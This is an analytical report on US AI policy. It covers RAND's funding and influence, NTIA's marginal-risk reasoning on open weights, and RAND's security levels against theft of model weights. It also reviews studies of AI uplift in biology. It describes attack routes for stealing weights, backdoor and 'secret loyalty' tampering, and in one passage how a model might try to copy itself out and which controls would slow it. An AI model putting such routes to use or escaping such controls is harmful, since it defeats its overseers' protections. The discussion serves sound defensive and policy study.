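Much of the criticism concerned RAND's funding. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that treated advanced AI as one of its main causes. A second gift, of $10.5 million, followed in October, the month of the order. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend both. He divided the second among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a center for research on China and a fund for producing information for policymakers. Further gifts from 2024 to 2025 totaled at least $16 million (author's calculation from the donors' lists).

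Cruz's letter wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). However, Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. According to Cruz, Matheny was also one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, a company subject to the order's reporting duties.

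The timing suggests that these gifts did not create RAND's position. On March 8, 2023, before either gift, Matheny warned senators about new cyber weapons and advanced biological weapons, and urged them to consider regulating AI and tracking the hardware it runs on (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). But his connection with Open Philanthropy was older. He had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. He then spent 15 months in the Biden White House before going to RAND. The newspaper noted that such ties don't show that donors dictate anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

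The order assigned NIST to write the red-team guidance, which made the agency's choice of advisers important. On December 14, 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that they asked how the institute would award money and who would oversee it. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) linked the letter to RAND and described concern about how research from such groups might influence NIST. The committee already knew RAND's views because Matheny had testified at its June hearing (House Science Committee, 2023).

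The letter also raised a scientific objection. Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cites it for the point that AI safety methods "are contested and lack scientific validity". This criticism is better than the one about donors because it would apply no matter who paid for the research. NIST could hardly write sound guidance for red-team tests if researchers disagreed about what the tests measured.

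### Expert advice or one community's priorities

RAND's defenders can point out that advising the government is its ordinary work and that Alstott had made his recommendations in public. Officials also needed someone to turn broad fears into duties that an agency could enforce, such as reporting whether a model helped testers find software flaws, because a company can't report test results on "the risk of extinction".

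Critics can reply that choosing which dangers to test for is a political decision, even when those dangers are described neutrally. The order's text partly supports them. Biden's introduction warned of fraud, discrimination and disinformation, and the order's definition of red-teaming includes discriminatory outputs. Yet the four topics companies had to report on were biological weapons, software flaws, influence on events through software, and self-replication. These topics fit the interests of a funder that filed its gifts to RAND under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

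The legal basis may also explain the emphasis on security. The Defense Production Act concerns national defense, so any duty based on it would have leaned toward security, whoever wrote the draft. The public evidence supports the claim that RAND influenced Section 4, but not that RAND's donors decided the section's contents. The two readings are compatible, since RAND could have given officials useful terms for the dangers it studied while drawing their attention away from others.

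### Marginal risk as an argument for waiting

The order also required a report on models whose weights anyone can download, which NTIA prepared. The agency asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July. The report recommended that the government not restrict such models "at this time".

The argument depended on marginal risk, which NTIA defined more strictly than RAND's biology study had. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater for a model with open weights than for one with closed weights, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. It also had to go beyond the risk from weights that developers had already released.

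Suppose beginners succeed at some harmful task 20 percent of the time with a search engine, 30 percent with the best open model already available, and 35 percent with a closed model whose safeguards they have bypassed. A company wants to release weights that would raise the figure to 40 percent. RAND's comparison with the internet would put the uplift at 20 percentage points. Under NTIA's conditions, the release adds only 5, because attackers can already reach 35 percent with the closed model. RAND was asking whether AI helps an attacker, while NTIA was asking whether publishing one more set of weights helps an attacker who has all the other options. A model that looks dangerous by RAND's measure could therefore seem not worth restricting by NTIA's.

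NTIA's baseline also rises with every release, which leaves it open to the "boiling frog" problem, where risk grows unnoticed in small steps. Once the company in the example has published its weights, 40 percent becomes the starting point for the next model. NTIA did warn that distributing an unsafe system isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and advised the government to monitor the models and prepare to act.

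NTIA acknowledged that the evidence of danger this advice relied on might appear only after a developer had released the model, and nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. It still wanted evidence before restricting a model, and its partial remedy was to watch the leading closed models, since open ones tend to match their abilities within months or years. Alstott had instead wanted safety reviews before publication, because proliferation "essentially cannot be stopped" afterward.

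NTIA got the term "marginal risk" largely from sources other than RAND. It cited Kapoor and colleagues for a marginal-risk framework and quoted commenters who had urged it to use the idea, including Stanford researchers, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce. Databricks, which releases open models, argued that the benefits "substantially outweigh the marginal risks". Companies that wanted to avoid restrictions had an interest in a test that was hard to meet, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing pandemics, also recommended the comparison. RAND's documented contribution was the evidence from its biology study.

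NTIA repeated the order's three-part definition in its glossary, but its public safety chapter covered only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. For those risks, NTIA could ask what an attacker might already do with a search engine, a closed model or existing hacking tools. The chapter did not cover evasion of human control, the only example in the definition without an outside attacker.

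## Stealing model weights: five tiers of attacker and five levels of security

Under the 2023 executive order, AI companies had to describe how they protected their model weights, but officials had no agreed way to judge those protections. RAND proposed one in May 2024 with *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, including Jeff Alstott, who had urged senators the year before to make developers prevent theft. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had helped write an interim version of the report in 2023.

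The report starts from the idea that a system can be judged secure only against a particular kind of attacker, so Nevo and colleagues matched each of their five security levels to a tier of attacker.

*Securing AI Model Weights* concentrates on weights partly because running a stolen copy costs far less than training a model. Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. They fill terabytes, so a defender has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy, and most employees can use a model without access to the weights themselves. A model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it and leave with it.

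### How RAND built the scale

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. Six did information security work for the government's national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. More than half therefore worked, or had worked, at the kind of organization that officials might one day require to meet the security levels. They knew what companies could realistically do, but they also had a stake in how good security was defined.

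The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI systems, unexpected access to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human spying. In one example, attackers took financial data on 110 million customers of the retailer Target after getting in through a contractor that serviced its heating and air conditioning. In another, soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar during the 2021 coup.

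Before listing an attack vector, the researchers looked for a real attack that had used it. When they found none, they still listed the vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that such attacks had happened in secret. Such testimony is hard to avoid when the attackers are intelligence agencies, but outside readers can't check it.

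For every vector, the experts estimated how likely an operation in each tier was to succeed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent).

RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps in the attack chain remained, so these figures are not the chance of stealing the weights. The experts also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic, widely available security.

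The table's 190 scores are also rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks without a number. RAND's researchers chose each score by judgment, as what they call the "center of mass" of opinion, and did not publish the spread. They disregarded any expert's claim that an attack was infeasible for a tier of attacker that had already carried it out.

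### The tiers and their matching levels

The table defines the attacker tiers (OC1 to OC5) and the matching security levels (SL1 to SL5), and lists a few of the measures that Nevo and colleagues add at each level.

| Tier of attack | Scale of the operation | Who might run it | Aim of the matching level | Some measures added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
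| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2: likely to stop most of these attempts | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely to stop crime syndicates or insiders | Restricted ways of using the weights, an insider-threat program |
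| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4: likely to stop most of these operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, investor vetting |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of targets | SL5: could plausibly stop most of these operations | A completely isolated network, armed guards, no one alone with the system |

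The tiers rank operations, so one government can appear in two of them. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether a particular state could steal a model's weights therefore depends partly on how much it wants them. A company can't observe this directly, and it may change as the company's model improves.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The upper levels also require more independent security layers, defenses that should each hold even if all the others fail, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A state that has stockpiled zero-days, software flaws that the makers don't yet know about, can expect to break some layers, so the defender needs spare ones. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent at SL3,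 about 6 percent at SL4 and about 0.4 percent at SL5 (author's calculation). This assumes the layers fail separately, but a single well-placed insider might get past several at once.

Officials will recognize many of the requirements from existing government programs. SL3 draws on a federal standard for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. At SL4, people with direct access to the weights go through a reliability program comparable to the one for US nuclear weapons personnel. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence. Agencies that already guard nuclear weapons or top-secret files therefore have some idea of what they would be asking a company to do.

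### How an attack vector determines a level

Nevo and colleagues added each defense at the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 for the attack that the defense guards against.

One vector is the "organizational leverage attack", in which an attacker gains financial or legal power over a company and uses it to get access. An investor might fund an AI developer and later press it to work with a partner that needs to connect to the developer's systems, and the developer's leaders may never realize what has happened.

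The experts scored this vector 1 for each of the three lower tiers, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A hobbyist or a criminal gang is unlikely to be able to buy influence over an AI company, while a leading state has a 40 to 60 percent chance of success in its routine operations and more than 80 percent in its top-priority ones. Since OC4 is the first tier to score above 1, the defense belongs in SL4. The researchers recommend vetting investors and other people in positions of influence, and they refer companies to US defense guidelines on foreign ownership. A company at SL3 could therefore have excellent software security without checking where its investors' money comes from.

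Defenses against bribery start one level earlier, at SL3, because its scores are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for OC1 through OC5. At SL3, the researchers introduce background checks for all employees and screening every six months for those with access to the weights. The jump from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3 probably comes partly from the way RAND grouped its attackers. OC3 includes people who already work for the company, and the score reflects whichever member of the tier is best placed to carry out the attack.

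The rule doesn't fully determine the security levels. One attack vector is finding an unguarded copy of sensitive data, which scores 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5. Applied strictly, the rule would put the defense in SL1, but at SL1 employees only have to keep sensitive data on company systems. The search for stray copies of the weights starts at SL2. RAND's researchers acknowledge that they adjusted the levels in repeated rounds with experts and did not derive them from the scores alone.

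RAND counts eight of the 38 vectors as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. (A summary figure in the report puts the number infeasible for nonstate attackers at "about a dozen".) The eight include organizational leverage, placing a trained agent among a company's job applicants, and backdoors deliberately built into access control systems. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may have no protection against these eight, which makes them one of the report's most useful findings for officials worried about foreign states.

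"Infeasible" is too strong a word for a score of 1, though, because it covers any chance of success up to 20 percent. If ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding by the same route, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent (author's calculation). RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the total risk, but the rule for assigning defenses doesn't account for the number of attackers.

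### Using a model's size to protect it

Much of the protection at the higher levels relies on weights being too large to copy quickly. From SL3 up, Nevo and colleagues want even authorized employees to work with the weights only in ways that make copying difficult. A researcher might send the model text and get text back, or use the weights freely in a sealed room with no network connection. Approved researchers could also run any program on the weights, with strict limits on how much data can leave.

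As an example of such a limit, they suggest a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. But RAND's researchers warn that a thief could store each weight with only four bits and still have a model that works well. If the company stores its weights with 16 bits each, the thief needs only a quarter of the data, which would take about 21 years to remove. The researchers also suggest limiting the number of accounts, for example to 50. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove the smaller copy in five months (author's calculations).

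Fifty full quotas would total 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model. That is inconsistent with the researchers' own example of a safe ceiling for this kind of access, which is less than 1 percent of the weights a year. The researchers offer the figures as illustrations and advise a large safety margin, but a company that copied the quota into its own rules would get much less protection than it expected.

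Limiting outgoing data also depends on dangerous models staying large. RAND's researchers write that these limits might stop working if much smaller models gained abilities too dangerous to let spread.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of good practice that many organizations already follow. They disagreed over the details of SL3, and much more fundamentally over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

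The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Nevo and colleagues took a middle position at SL3, allowing up to 100 people to run their own programs on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to copy them. The experts were also split on limiting outgoing data, which some called extremely useful and others called both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

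The experts' estimates about attackers followed the same pattern. They were much closer together for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5, and closer for ordinary hacking than for spying, physical intrusion or attacks through suppliers. The experts agreed that insider threats are serious, and that nobody knows how well attacks aimed specifically at AI systems will work.

The framework is least reliable for the attackers that matter most to governments. An official can be fairly confident about what stops an amateur or an opportunist, but RAND's experts disagreed most about what would stop a foreign intelligence agency, the kind of attacker that makes model theft a national security problem. The researchers also think their assessments may understate the danger, because attacks by capable states often stay hidden for years.

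RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach SL5. Companies earn money from their models by putting them online, and the researchers didn't believe that products then on the market could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. They called for new hardware that would hold the weights in a sealed device and let users do only a few things with them. Building it would take further research and development, and reaching SL5 in full would probably require help from the national security community.

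SL5 is defined more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at those levels "can likely thwart" an attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. Parts of the benchmark were also unfinished. For example, it includes a tamperproof enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but that US standard for cryptographic hardware has only four levels.

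### What officials and companies could now say to each other

A company that calls its model secure tells an official little, because it hasn't said which attackers it expects to stop. If it says the model is at SL3, the official knows that the company expects to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a foreign intelligence agency. The official can then ask whether such an agency is likely to want the model and, if so, which SL4 measures the company lacks and how long they would take to put in place.

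Nevo and colleagues wanted to make this kind of conversation possible. They argue that companies have good reasons to keep some details of their security private, but one security team's unusual view of the threat could affect far more people than the company's customers and shareholders. General cybersecurity frameworks had moved toward letting each organization set its own requirements, which is less reasonable when a breach would do much of its harm to the public than when it would mainly harm the organization itself.

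The researchers also had the companies' own safety policies in mind. In late 2023, Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy and OpenAI its preparedness framework, both of which tie the precautions for a model to how dangerous it is. Such policies often define their levels by the attackers that a model should withstand. But according to RAND, they had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures". A company could promise to keep its weights from terrorists without saying what it would install, whom it would vet or how it would test the result. RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint for those security plans.

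RAND did not offer the five security levels as a standard, and repeatedly warned against using them as one. The researchers feared that a fixed list could distract a company from its particular weaknesses. They also provided no procedure for certifying that a company had reached a level. A company's claim to be at SL3 is therefore more specific than a claim to be "secure", but it is still the company's own judgment unless someone outside has tested it.

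RAND's researchers also leave others to decide how much security a given model should have. The levels describe what it would take to stop each kind of attacker, so a government could accept the whole framework and still leave a very capable model at SL2. Choosing a level requires judging how dangerous the model is, which depends on the kind of uplift that the biology experiments tried to measure.

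Others have since tried to build the levels into policy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts from the duty of companies to tell the government how they protect their weights. It suggests that these protections could become stricter and more formal as models improve, and gives SL1 to SL5 as an example of how to codify them. Like RAND, it says companies may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies to reach the highest levels.

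*AI Integrity* (2026) applies RAND's levels to tampering, a danger that the weights report left out. A spy who can't copy a model might still add a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only the spy knows how to use. Someone might also train a model to have a "secret loyalty", so that it serves their interests without its users knowing. The paper proposes that NIST develop voluntary standards with three levels of protection, matched to attackers at OC3, OC4 and OC5. RAND's attacker tiers carry over easily because they describe what an attacker can do, whatever the attacker wants. The defenses are harder to reuse, since limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a terabyte of weights but do little to stop someone from changing the model where it is.

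### Protecting ideas as well as weights

In 2024, RAND set aside secrets that were smaller and harder to guard than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how to protect one group of these secrets, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Nevo was again a co-author.

These insights can save a developer a lot of computing power. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend held, a developer using methods two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power for the same result (author's calculation). A thief who learned the newer methods could avoid needing most of that extra computing power without stealing any weights.

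Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five tiers of attacker and identified 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. They defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) and renamed the earlier levels, which cover weights, WSL1 to WSL5. To protect its insights, a company first needs a suitable weight level for the models involved, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. It then adds further measures. A company may aim for different levels, such as WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

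The main difference is that an insight has no single location. It can be in code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and someone can give it away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Limits on outgoing data don't protect a secret that fits in a sentence. The paper's central principle is instead compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that fewer people and devices hold all of it. Intelligence agencies have long organized their secrets this way.

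ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat program and a more strictly divided network. ISL4 and ISL5 could add isolated facilities, personnel vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel, remote work and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more here than they do for weights, because a company can restrict access to a file without restricting everyone's conversations.

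The new report also shows a weakness in ranking attackers by resources, which are a much poorer guide to the danger when a secret can leak without any attack. Experts consulted for the report rated human spying and other risks outside computer security as highly feasible for attackers in every tier, from OC1 to OC5. Employees who say too much at a conference or a party are a major risk, and amateurs can overhear them as easily as professionals can. For stealing weights, by contrast, bribery scored only 1 in the two lowest tiers.

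### Turning SL5 into a standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first version of a set of requirements for the level that RAND had called unattainable. A dedicated project developed it over several months with frontier AI laboratories, government partners and security experts. The standard concentrates on work that companies have to plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing new skills in-house. According to its abstract, companies can't add these features at short notice, so they must start now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

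The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls that US agencies and many other high-security organizations already use. An overlay lists only what has to change, so a company that follows the catalog can see what it still has to do, and an official who knows the catalog doesn't have to learn a new system. For physical security, the standard draws on ICD 705, the rules for rooms in which US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence.

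This goes further than RAND did. In 2024, its researchers said their levels were not a standard and left parts of SL5 to future research. The new document also describes the goal a little more boldly, as a system that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations", whereas RAND said it might thwart "most" of them. But it expresses the same doubts as RAND about whether companies can reach that goal alone. Some requirements approximate capabilities that only governments have, and according to the abstract, government involvement may ultimately be necessary.

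The laboratories' involvement shows that the levels had become a shared reference for companies and government. But a company could help write the standard and call it useful while deciding that SL5 is too burdensome to adopt, so this involvement doesn't show that any company has reached SL5 or committed to reaching it.

### What a single scale leaves out

Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that they compressed many qualities of an attacker, including money, skill, staff, equipment and existing access, into one scale. On this scale, each tier has all the abilities of the tiers below it. Real attackers don't always fit that order. A rich group may have unskilled hackers, and an employee who can't hack may have the right password.

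Insiders fit the scale worst. RAND grouped them in OC3 with crime syndicates and well-funded terrorists because defending against each takes a similar investment, although it admits that the measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore requires defenses against all of them. A company with every defense against criminals but no insider-threat program would fall short of SL3, as would a company with a full insider-threat program but weak defenses against criminals. If both were rated SL2, an official who saw only the rating couldn't tell them apart. The grouping also leaves SL2 without any protection designed for insiders, even though the researchers call them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

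The feasibility scores may become outdated sooner than the tiers. The researchers defined the tiers by comparison, so an operation counts as OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months. One criminal who achieved the same with the help of AI would also belong in OC3, so the framework can describe uplift as a move to a higher tier. But the scores reflect what experts believed in 2024. If AI makes an attack easier for everyone, a defense that RAND placed in SL4 may belong in SL3.

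The framework also covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It leaves out sabotage, misuse by ordinary customers using a company's normal service, and what to do after a theft. It does not apply once a developer has published its weights, because anyone can then download them. Two months after RAND's report, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the publication of weights for the time being. A company could therefore spend heavily to keep a model from foreign spies while a competitor legally published a similar one. RAND's researchers say that whether to publish a model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access to it, but the security levels don't help with that judgment.

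Most of the analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret, but a developer's own government poses a different problem. The researchers note that companies will find it much harder to protect themselves in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. Such a government may be able to threaten employees, enter buildings or change the law. Yet SL5 probably requires help from national security agencies, so a company seeking the best protection from foreign governments may have to let its own government examine its systems more closely.

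The attackers are all people or organizations, and no model tries to steal its own weights in any of the report's scenarios. AI systems appear as the thing worth stealing, as tools for writing deceptive emails, and as filters that block suspicious requests. The closest case is a model that runs harmful code or produces an output that opens a way into the company's network, but it does so because a human attacker has manipulated it.

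Some of the defenses would nevertheless work against a model that tried to escape. A cable that can carry only a little data slows down any copying of the weights, whether by a person or by the model. At SL4, Nevo and colleagues recommend running software alongside the weights that repeatedly tries to replicate itself and contact the internet, to test whether the isolation holds. They meant this as a check against human thieves, but it also imitates what a self-copying model might do. Background checks, investor vetting and the threat of prosecution, however, have no effect on a model that is itself the insider.

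## Breaking a biological attack into steps: the dispute over hands-on skill

RAND's 2024 exercise found no significant benefit from AI in planning a biological attack. In June 2025, two other RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, used the same vocabulary of actors, steps and uplift but reached a much more worrying conclusion. Their working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argued that existing safety tests underestimate the danger, largely because testers assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. RAND published the final version on December 31, 2025.

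The assumption is reassuring because if the necessary skill comes only from practice in a laboratory, a chatbot can't supply it, however much biology it can explain.

### From tacit knowledge to "elements of success"

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1960s, arguing that science depends partly on know-how researchers pick up through practice and tradition. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge by whether people can easily put it into words, so knowledge stops being tacit once someone has written it down.

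Brent and McKelvey first divide a technical project into "elements of success", the things a person has to get right, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They then ask which of these elements someone could describe in words. Finally, they test whether AI models describe those elements accurately.

For the second step, they relied partly on the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training but learned what he needed from the internet and kept notes on the problems he ran into. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they judged his chemistry to be more complex than the biological work they had in mind. They also reviewed earlier efforts to write down how to do such work.

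For the third step, Brent and McKelvey conversed with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024. They judged the models' guidance on a test case accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users toward a biological weapon.

Another RAND team, which included McKelvey, tried to automate this kind of check. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they asked 11 models for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques and used software to grade the answers. They found a model could provide relevant instructions, but said the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study.

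The Breivik case is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes replace training with reading, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Breivik is known because he succeeded, so his case doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. He also had no chatbot, and if the internet was enough for him, a model might add little to what people like him can already do.

The conversations show that the models could put the instructions into words, which Brent and McKelvey needed to establish to challenge the tacit knowledge assumption. But the conversations don't measure uplift, because there was no comparison with people using only the internet. The researchers could also tell a good answer from a bad one, which a beginner might not be able to do.

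### How a chain locates the bottleneck

Both sides of the dispute reason about an attack chain, but they can agree about the chain and still disagree about the danger. Suppose a beginner trying to repair an old radio has a 50 percent chance of finding the right circuit diagram, an 80 percent chance of getting the parts, a 10 percent chance of soldering them correctly and a 50 percent chance of tuning the set. If the steps are independent, the chance of a working radio is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2 percent.

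| What a chatbot improves | Chance of a working radio |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| Finding the diagram, from 50% to 100% | 4% |
| Soldering, from 10% to 30% | 6% |
| Every step except soldering, to 100% | 10% |

Soldering is the bottleneck because, while it stays at 10 percent, the whole repair can't succeed more than 10 percent of the time, even with perfect help on every other step. Making a step certain multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/*p*, where *p* is the step's original chance of success. A chatbot's help with the diagram can therefore at most double the overall chance, while help with soldering could raise it up to tenfold.

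Brent and McKelvey's method is to divide the soldering step further, which shows how a chatbot could help more than a skeptic would expect with a task that takes a steady hand. Perhaps the beginner has a 20 percent chance of knowing what a good joint looks like and, after learning that, a 50 percent chance of making one. Together these give the original 10 percent. A chatbot that raised the first figure to 80 percent would raise the chance of success to 40 percent for soldering and 8 percent for the whole repair.

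The dispute is therefore about whether the hard steps mainly require knowledge, manual skill or materials, which affects where officials should put defenses. Restricting what models tell people could prevent attacks if knowledge is the main obstacle, but controls on laboratories and suppliers would do more if the obstacle is manual skill or materials.

### The skeptics' case

A group led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, Peppin and colleagues, made the skeptical case in December 2024. They pointed out that getting information is usually an early stage, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and specialized skills. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They also found no experiments linking the information people get from language models to success at later stages. They concluded that the available evidence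 did not support the popular concerns about AI and biological weapons.

In their abstract, Brent and McKelvey challenge "recent claims that current models pose minimal biosecurity risk". The abstract doesn't name the review, but the paper responds to the kind of argument the review makes. Both groups agree that tests should cover the whole chain, but they disagree about what to believe until such tests exist. Peppin's group wants evidence that a model helps with the later steps, while Brent and McKelvey want evidence that those steps would stop someone who has a model.

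*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, had already answered the objection that knowledge isn't the true bottleneck. It argued that automation and outsourcing might make today's obstacles easier to overcome, and that some knowledge helps people get past other kinds of obstacles. It added that, to a first approximation, an increase in dangerous knowledge raises the risk even when other bottlenecks remain. This last point is true only if the other steps are possible at all.

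### What happened when beginners went into a laboratory

Researchers at the US government-funded Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a harmless three-day hands-on task (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

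This is very weak evidence because so few people took part. If AI made no difference, chance would still favor the AI group by at least this much about 26 percent of the time (author's calculation). Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The results after a second attempt are unclear, because the researchers report a total of three out of five for the group without AI, but their description of the attempts adds up to two.

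The pilot was more useful for showing how a model can fail when helping with lab work. In early sessions, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, and it often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Text-based o1 seemed to fix this, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

A much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed at Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models ran without the classifiers that companies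 use to block dangerous requests, so refusals were less of a problem than in RAND's 2024 exercise.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which represented skills an attacker might need. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

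So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favored AI. In one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the required point. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

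If help multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9 (author's calculation). The real tasks were not independent, and the same statistical model put the gain for the three core tasks together at only 1.32 times, again with an interval that includes the possibility of no effect. Still, modest gains at individual steps can compound over a long chain, so officials shouldn't dismiss them.

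The trial supports each side on a different point. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn some techniques best by watching them. That favors the view that text can't replace demonstration. But more than half of the beginners without AI completed the task that planners had expected to be hard because it required hands-on skill. This supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that testers had overrated that barrier.

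Neither result settles what would happen in a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project, so participants avoided several obstacles an attacker would face. But an attacker might practice for longer than eight weeks or be better at using a model. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can sometimes diagnose a problem from a photograph.

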